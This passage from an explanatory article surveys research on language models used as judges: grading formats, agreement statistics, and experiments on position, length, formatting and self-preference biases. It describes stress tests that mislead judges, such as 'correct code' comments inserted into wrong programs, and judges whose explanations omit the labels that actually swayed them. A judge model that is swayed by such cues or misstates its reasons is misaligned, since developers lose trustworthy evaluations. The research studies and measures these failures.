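# Language models as judges of model responses: biases, stylistic preferences and the limits of correct-or-incorrect grading

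## How one language model grades another's answers

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares answers written by language models. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce a reply to a text called the prompt. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that every model answers. Since 2023, language models have done much of the grading, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge's prompt contains the question, one or more answers and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. For example, *WorldDB* (Ganesan, 2026) tested a memory system for AI agents by having Claude Opus 4.7 answer 500 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers.

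A score produced this way depends on the judge as well as on the answers. Judges can favour answers that are long, use headings and lists, or resemble their own writing. If the judge can only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", a nearly correct answer gets the same mark as one that is entirely wrong.

### Why free text needs a judge

Researchers treat human grading as the standard for checking other methods, but it is slow. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), human graders spent more than a minute on each answer, even when they had an accepted answer to compare it with. At that pace, grading twenty models on a 500-question benchmark takes more than 160 hours.

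Many benchmarks avoid the problem by using multiple choice, which a simple program can mark. But picking an option is easier than producing an answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to guess the correct option when given the options but not the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

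The method that takes the least computation for grading free-text answers is string matching, in which a program compares each answer with a reference answer already accepted as correct. This works when only one string is right, but a correct answer in ordinary language has many paraphrases, and even a mathematical expression can be written in many ways. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject for trivial reasons. For example, it can reject "f(x)=2x" because the reference answer, "f(x) = 2 x", has extra spaces.

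Such rejections are common. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic checkers, an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker found that 38.5% were correct. These checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The answers they accept in mathematics are almost always correct. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had deemed correct. Gemini was itself acting as a judge, so its errors may explain some of the disagreement, though hardly most of it.

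Counting shared words is less strict than requiring an exact match, but it still measures wording. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared several automatic scores with human grades on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The word-overlap score's correlation with the human grades was at most 0.451, while the weakest judge model's was 0.653.

### The judging formats

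A judge might grade answers to the question "Who discovered penicillin, and in what year?" against the reference answer "Alexander Fleming, 1928". One model could answer "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929, while working at St Mary's Hospital in London", which has the right name but the wrong year (Fleming published the finding in 1929). A second model could answer "Fleming, 1928." The table shows what a judge would read in each format and what it would return if it made no mistake.

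| Format | What the judge reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | The question and both answers | "The second answer is better" |
| Pointwise scoring | The question and one answer | A number, perhaps 5 out of 10 for the first answer and 9 for the second |
| Binary grading against a reference | The question, the reference answer and one answer | "Incorrect" for the first answer, "correct" for the second |
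| Rubric grading | The question, one answer and a list of criteria: names Fleming (1 point), gives 1928 (1 point) | 1 of 2 points for the first answer, 2 of 2 for the second |

The standard pairwise prompt comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to give a brief explanation, and to end with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. These criteria can conflict, and the prompt does not rank them. Accuracy favours "Fleming, 1928", but depth and level of detail favour the answer with the wrong year. A pairwise verdict also only compares the two answers with each other, so one of two wrong answers can still win. The number of comparisons grows quickly too, since twenty models make 190 pairs for every question.

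Pointwise scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, needs only one call to the judge per answer. Its weakness is the scale, because their prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10 but doesn't specify how many points a right name with a wrong year should get. The 5 in the table could as well be a 3 or a 7. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Researchers still need absolute scores for tasks such as marking student work, where, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out, the result becomes sensitive to missing steps and to fine decisions about partial credit.

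With a reference answer, the judge only has to check whether two short texts mean the same thing, and doesn't have to supply the year Fleming discovered penicillin. Binary grading then marks the answer correct or incorrect, so "Fleming, 1929", which is one year off, gets the same score as "Louis Pasteur, 1850". Some evaluations record finer distinctions but leave them out of the score. The grader in *SanSi* (2026) chooses among four labels: correct, partial, hedged (several candidate answers, one of them right) and wrong. Only "correct" counts towards the score, so an answer that named Fleming but gave no year would be labelled "partial" and count as a miss.

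With a rubric, a judge scores the parts of an answer separately. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and each question can have its own criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses criteria with several levels, on questions that carry official point values. A judge can also give partial credit without a written list of criteria. In *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a collection of school examination questions, an answer that finds two of four correct options scores 0.5. How much detail a rubric preserves depends on who wrote it. If the penicillin rubric had contained only the criterion "names the discoverer and the year", the first answer would have scored zero again.

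### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues named the practice and were the first to study it systematically. They had noticed that existing benchmarks, mostly short questions with fixed answers, could not distinguish between chat assistants that people found very different to use, so they built two sources of human preferences. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers to these questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

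Judge models became popular because GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was found to agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, and GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. This exclusion removed more than a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would have agreed 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4 therefore agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other, but humans often disagreed on this task.

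The same paper named most of the problems that later research has pursued. One was position bias, a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. Another was verbosity bias, now more often called length bias, which is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues also suspected a "self-enhancement bias", or self-preference, where a judge scores its own answers above equally good answers by others, but they had too little data to establish it.

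Zheng and colleagues also found that judges grade mathematics badly, sometimes even on problems they can solve. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One model answered $115 and the other $295, both wrong. GPT-4, acting as judge, endorsed $295 and wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When it wasn't shown the two answers, GPT-4 solved the same problem correctly, getting $280. Zheng and colleagues then had the judge solve each problem first and inserted its solution into the prompt as a reference answer. On a test of ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, failures fell from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20.

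### Random error and bias

The $295 verdict is a false pass, a wrong answer that the judge marks correct. A false fail is a right answer that the judge marks incorrect. Most string-matching errors are false fails, while the errors of judges without a reference answer tend to be false passes. When Chandak and colleagues compared the judges DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini with human graders, more than 80% of the judges' errors were false passes.

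Grading errors matter less if they are random, meaning as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Random errors largely cancel out over many questions, and their remaining effect on the score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If chance variation typically moves a score by 5 points on a test of 100 questions, it moves the score by about half a point on a test of 10,000.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and adding more questions does not remove it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which bias reverses a result. A new version of a system answers 65% of questions correctly and the old version 63%. The judge passes 5% of the wrong answers from either version and 90% of the old version's correct answers, but only 87% of the new version's. The old version therefore scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so the improvement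 looks like a slight loss. A larger test would make that conclusion, in Schultzberg's words, "more precise rather than less biased". If the judge had been equally strict with both versions, the new version would still have scored higher, though by less than two points. Even a judge that treats all systems alike distorts their scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that only a perfect judge gives an unbiased raw pass rate at every level of accuracy.

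Asking the judge again does not help much either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that one of the most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest position bias. Majority votes have a related problem, because the panel's members tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the actual accuracy of panels drawn from a single model with two predictions. On LLMBar, a set of paired answers, the prediction that assumed independent errors was typically off by about 8 percentage points, while the one that allowed for shared errors was off by less than one.

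### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To find out how good a judge is, researchers usually have people grade the same answers and count how often judge and human agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned passes and fails at their usual rates regardless of the answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no higher than expected by chance.

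Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers, each passes 80, and they agree on 80:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First grader fails** | 10 | 10 |

By chance, both graders would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so $p_e$ = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. It is low because the second grader failed only half of the 20 answers that the first grader failed.

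Real judges produce similar figures. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges graded the requests that AI agents send to outside software. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.419. The human graders in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averaged a kappa of 0.801 with one another, though on a different task.

Comparing a kappa with a raw percentage can mislead if the two treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But their 85% excludes ties and their kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted.

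Kappa also doesn't show why a judge and a human disagree, or whether the labels they use are adequate. If both mark "Fleming, 1929" incorrect, they agree completely, but neither label records that half of the answer was right. Research on judge models therefore needs to examine what affects a judge's score besides the quality of an answer, and what information is lost when answers are graded only as correct or incorrect.

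## Experiments that change an answer's presentation but not its content

Researchers can test whether a feature such as bold type or extra length sways a judge by changing only that feature and asking the judge again. For example, the answer "Fleming, 1928" might become a bulleted list with the name and the year in bold. If the verdict changes more often after this edit than when the judge grades the original text again, the formatting caused the difference. Ordinary evaluation data can't show this as clearly, because long or well-formatted answers are often better in other ways too.

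The experimenter decides how strong the change is and which answers receive it, so these experiments don't measure how often a feature matters in ordinary use. For example, in *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built the test JudgeBench-Pro by adding misleading features to wrong answers and keeping only the pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged whichever answer came first. GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs. So what misleads one model often misleads another, but the figure doesn't estimate GPT-4o's error rate on unselected answers.

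Some experiments add a feature such as markdown to one of two equally good answers, so the correct verdict is a tie and any consistent preference is bias. Others add it to the worse of two answers, to test whether it outweighs a real difference in quality. A judge can strongly prefer markdown when the answers are equally good but rarely choose the worse answer because of it, so percentages from the two designs are not comparable.

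### Equally good answers in different formats

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on equally good answers to 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote three kinds of pairs:

- **Style:** the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders.
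- **Length:** a base answer averaging 64 words and an expanded version averaging 178 words, with more elaboration but no new facts.
- **Position:** the same answer twice.

The judges could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Soumik then calculated a bias score for each feature:

$$b = P(\text{judge picks the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge picks the other answer})$$

The feature is markdown for style, being the longer answer for length, and appearing first for position. The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count towards neither side. If a judge never called a tie, a style score of 0.68 would mean that markdown won 84% of the comparisons and prose 16%.

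| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Chose a complete answer over a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Style bias was the largest of the three for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger.

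The last column comes from 25 further pairs, in which Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually chose the complete version, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for concise answers doesn't extend to answers with parts missing. That preference is less certain than the style result. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be longer was also shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the longer answer was not always the padded one.

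Style bias varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 on mathematics and on factual questions, choosing markdown every time, but 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45) and slightly for coding (−0.15). Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, but the difference between factual and creative questions is large. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score of 0.68 would probably understate its bias on a benchmark of factual questions.

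### Whether formatting helps readers

A judge's preference for headings and lists might reflect quality rather than bias, because they can make an answer easier to read. Soumik allows that this may be true of technical answers.

To test the objection, two people read 30 of the style pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They saw the markdown displayed as headings and bullets, so they got any readability benefit it offered. They preferred markdown in 57% of their 60 choices. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o was close to the human figure, at 53%.

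This check was very small, and one of its two annotators was Soumik, who had designed the pairs. The annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would produce, which suggests that neither format was clearly better. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the human rate could be as high as 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be above that, and Llama would be just above it. (Llama chose prose on only 3% of the pairs and called the rest ties, so its 73% understates how far it leaned.) That margin covers only chance variation in the choices, not whether two people are representative of readers in general, and 30 pairs are too few to show whether readers want markdown for mathematics and prose for stories.

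The check is therefore good evidence that the strongest judges' near-unanimous preference went beyond what these two readers wanted, but weak evidence about how much formatting an average reader likes. The average reader's taste matters little for many evaluations. If a score is supposed to measure whether an answer is correct, readability shouldn't affect it.

### Misleading features on the worse answer

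Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether such features can make a judge pick the worse answer. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. For seven of its 12 biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening or removing the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For the other five, the researchers changed the order of the answers, the surrounding prompt or the opening words of the better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the pairs with altered answers, and the researchers discarded those in which its choice no longer matched the human one, leaving 4,504 comparisons.

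Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts correct before the change}}$$

The table gives this rate for three of the 18 judges.

| Bias | What changes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
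| Length | Worse answer becomes longer | 11.2% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| Beauty | Worse answer gets attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 41.1% |
| Authority | Worse answer cites authorities | 3.1% | 5.6% | 28.2% |
| Assertiveness | Worse answer sounds certain | 5.9% | 10.3% | 35.3% |
| Sycophancy | Worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 39.7% |
| Sentiment | Worse answer gets an emotional tone | 5.5% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
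| Concreteness | Worse answer gets figures and technical terms | 1.7% | 5.6% | 45.5% |
| Bandwagon | Prompt says most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5% | 8.8% | 43.6% |
| Reflection | "Wait, let me think" appears before the worse answer | 11.9% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Position | Worse answer moves to first place | 9.6% | 9.1% | 52.8% |
| Gender | Better answer states its author's gender | 10.3% | 18.9% | 16.3% |
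| Race | Better answer states its author's race | 12.7% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| **Overall** | | **10.2%** | **12.3%** | **35.2%** |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was most vulnerable to formatting, which fits Soumik's result for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. Authority and tone affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less. Length was o4-mini's main weakness.

A judge could be accurate on the original pairs and still be swayed by these features. Two of the judges Zhou and colleagues tested were reward models, which give each answer a score without explaining it. Both were right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one had a bias sensitivity rate of 23.3% and the other 11.4%.

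The rate overstates the damage to a strong judge's accuracy because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Some of these reversals probably come from rewording in general rather than from the feature itself. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and little of that imbalance can be noise.

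### Comments and variable names in computer code

Computer code allows a stricter version of the experiment, since a comment in a program has no effect on what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five programming languages from a programming contest. They removed all existing comments and asked six judges to mark each program correct or incorrect, without a reference solution or test results. They then made six kinds of changes:

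- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that misdescribe the task
- random strings in place of variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses.

The "correct code" comment made every judge more lenient. With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 83% of correct Python programs, up from 64%, but it also passed 35% of incorrect ones, up from 19%. GPT-4o passed 49% of incorrect programs, up from 37%. Claims of expertise had much smaller effects, often within two percentage points.

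Other changes led judges to fail correct programs. GPT-4o passed 86.5% of correct Java programs, but only 59.8% when comments misdescribed the task. The question was whether the program worked, though a human reviewer might also object to a misleading comment. When a comment suggested that the author was a beginner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 48% of correct JavaScript programs instead of 67%.

Meaningless complexity could also help an incorrect program pass. Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings makes code harder to read, yet it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false passes on Python from 19% to 31%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false passes from about 37% to 53%. Eight extra functions also make the program much longer, so length bias may explain part of the increase.

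### Cues missing from the judge's explanation

*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) tested whether judges' explanations reveal such influences, using labels unrelated to the content of the text. The test used 100 pairs of explanatory answers from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. One label dated a text to 1950 or 2025, and another attributed it to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown author. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the first text won when it had the favoured label.

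GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both favoured texts labelled as new, and they ranked the supposed authors in the same order: expert, human, language model, unknown. On the creative texts, the date label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. With 100 pairs, the 4-point shift is about four verdicts and could be chance, but the 16-point shift is less likely to be. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations and justified their verdicts by the content of the texts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges almost never acknowledged labels about authorship.

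A judge's sensible explanation is therefore no evidence that it ignored irrelevant cues. To test this, researchers have to change a cue and see whether the verdict changes.

### Why findings on position bias conflict

Soumik concluded that position bias is now negligible, but Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with each pair shown in both orders and no option to call a tie. The judges picked the same position both times, and so changed their preferred summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Results differ even for the same model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at most 0.04 for position bias in Soumik's experiment but 0.125 on the measure that Norman and colleagues used.

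Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Soumik's position pairs contained the same text twice, and a judge that may call a tie can easily do so when the answers are identical. The results were different for real answers from MT-Bench. Soumik ran each of 400 comparisons in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. This raised the number of ties from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o, so at least 69 of its verdicts depended on the order or varied between calls. Across the five judges, at least 8% to 17% of verdicts were unstable in this way.

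A score that subtracts a judge's preference for one position from its preference for the other can also hide instability. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) therefore distinguishes position consistency, how often a judge picks the same answer after a swap, from preference fairness, whether its errors favour one position. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, when the summaries came before the article, the judge GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary was shown first in both orders for 11.3% of pairs, and whichever was shown second for 12.3%. Subtracting these figures gives a bias of only one percentage point, although nearly a quarter of the verdicts depended on the order.

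Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the texts. When one answer is clearly better, its position rarely changes the verdict. Zarei and colleagues suggest that their judges relied on position because the summaries were so similar. However, they didn't measure quality directly, and the pairs on which judges changed their verdicts were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the others.

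The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of a judge's position bias. Judges in the summary experiment usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Describing a judge as simply preferring the first or the second answer is therefore misleading.

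Newer judges are often more stable, but not always. On the position test in JudgeBiasBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 52.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while the more recent Qwen3-8B had 45.8%. Related models can also differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. With minimal reasoning, the newer GPT-5-mini changed its preferred summary in 27% to 49% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs, depending on the layout. To know whether its own judge has the problem, a team needs to test it on its own prompt and answers.

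### Why findings on length bias conflict

Experiments on length often differ in what the extra words contain. In the summary experiment, when length was unrestricted, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because a longer summary can include more of the article's facts. When Zarei and colleagues held every summary to 10% of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%.

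Lai and colleagues lengthened wrong answers, for which extra length could not justify a better grade. Roughly doubling their length raised the error rates of two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, by about 32 percentage points on average. Cutting the answers back to roughly their original length brought the error rates down to their starting level or below, though cutting an answer short can also make it look worse.

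Pointwise scoring has produced the opposite result. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score answers to 50 questions from 1 to 10. Padded answers usually scored slightly lower than the originals; the average score GPT-4o gave fell from 9.12 to 8.78. Gao and colleagues attribute this to their detailed prompt, which emphasised correctness and relevance. But they had selected questions whose original answers scored near the top of the scale, so padding could lower a score much more easily than raise it. The experiment shows that judges don't always reward padding, but it is a poor test of whether padding can raise the score of a mediocre answer.

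The judge's instructions can also change the direction of the bias. Claude Sonnet 4's length score of −0.12 came from a minimal prompt. The score rose to +0.06 when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to +0.14 with a more elaborate prompt. These differences are small for 50 pairs, but GPT-4o's score also rose, from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28. A length bias measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

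### Tested remedies

The most common remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. In Soumik's experiment, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the other four judges gained three points or less. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better and the other is superficially attractive, the remedy reduced agreement for all five judges, including GPT-4o, which fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

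The results differ largely because of ties. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels in Soumik's sample were ties, while four of the five judges called ties only 3% to 4% of the time, so turning unstable verdicts into ties often brought them closer to the human labels. On LLMBar, a tie always counts as an error. The loss there occurred because swapping turned some verdicts that had been correct in the original order into ties, not because it made the judges less able to recognise the better answer.

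Soumik's combined strategy also runs each comparison in both orders, but the judge is prompted to reason step by step and give scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points, from 58.0% to 69.5%, and its Cohen's kappa from 0.358 to 0.522. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points and reached 71.0%, the highest agreement in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 started with the lowest agreement, so it had the most room to improve.

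The combined strategy did not reduce Claude Sonnet 4's bias towards markdown, as its style score went from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree better with human votes and still reward formatting. Step-by-step reasoning alone, which needs only one call, reduced the score to 0.49. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. For this judge, the best strategy for matching votes on MT-Bench was not the best one for reducing style bias or resisting superficially attractive answers.

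In the summary experiment, letting the judge call a tie did not on its own make verdicts more reliable. It made them less consistent in six of eight combinations of judge and layout, often because a judge named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by also having the judges assess one criterion at a time and write an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. However, most of the stable verdicts were ties. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, and the researchers didn't test whether people would agree with the judges' verdicts.

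Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging each program. On incorrect programs, the average effect of the misleading changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points. But the judge's accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones.

Training can reduce the measured biases further. Zhou and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the wrong answer had the misleading feature, and its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The trained judge was then more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%). This suggests that it had partly learned to reject answers with these features, which would bias it against good answers that are long or well formatted.

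Another approach is to change the answers instead of the judge. Zarei and colleagues did this by limiting answer length, while some leaderboards correct for length statistically after judging. For style, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, but did not include this among the strategies tested.

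## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may have written the best answers. Researchers can test for a bias towards bold type by adding it to an answer without changing the content, but if they ask another model to write the answer, its quality may change too. Experiments on self-preference therefore have to separate bias from quality, and much of the apparent bias disappears when they do.

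### What a win rate leaves open

Suppose three judges each compare their own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and one answer is always better. Each judge chooses its own answer 70 times:

| Judge | Questions on which its own answer is better | Chooses its own better answer | Chooses its own worse answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |
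| C | 80 | 66 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 70% |

Judge A makes no mistakes. Judge B's win rate is 20 points higher than it should be, and Judge C's is 10 points lower, although C also chose its own answer four times when it was the worse one.

Mahbub and Feng (2025) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answers in 73% of comparisons on a reading test. Its answers were better in 66% of the comparisons, so most of its choices in its own favour were correct.

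Even Judge B's 20 errors don't prove self-preference. B answered those questions badly, so it may also be bad at judging them, and it might have chosen another model's bad answers just as often.

### Pairs of equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally rated ones from the other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

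An impartial judge would pick its own answer in half of these pairs at most, and in fewer if its verdicts changed with the order. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline taken from pairs in which both answers came from other models and one was designated as the target:

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{picks own answer twice}) - P(\text{picks target answer twice})$$

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, +0.307. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. The section on Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers Anthropic's test of the model for self-preference.

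Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences in style and length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Under their definition, either answer in a pair can be the target, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that favours markdown and uses more of it than other models do will pick its own answers more often, but the baseline still can't exceed 50%. A positive score therefore shows that a judge favours answers like those it writes, but not necessarily because it wrote them.

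The paired answers were also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. This was a hard test, because the researchers had chosen answers with similar scores. The main results also held when the researchers varied the permitted gap from 0 to 0.75. Random scoring errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a preference shared by the two scoring models could affect which answers count as equal.

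### Answers with the same human rating

People can supply the measure of quality instead. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness, conciseness and factual correctness, and the nine models then scored the same answers with the same rubric. The researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

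$$\text{judge's score} = a + b \times \text{human score} + g \times \text{own} + f \times \text{family}$$

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The terms $a$ and $b$ allow for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than people, while $g$ measures self-preference and $f$ measures family preference. In the researchers' example, $a$ is 0, $b$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals doesn't automatically appear biased, because the comparison is between answers with the same human rating.

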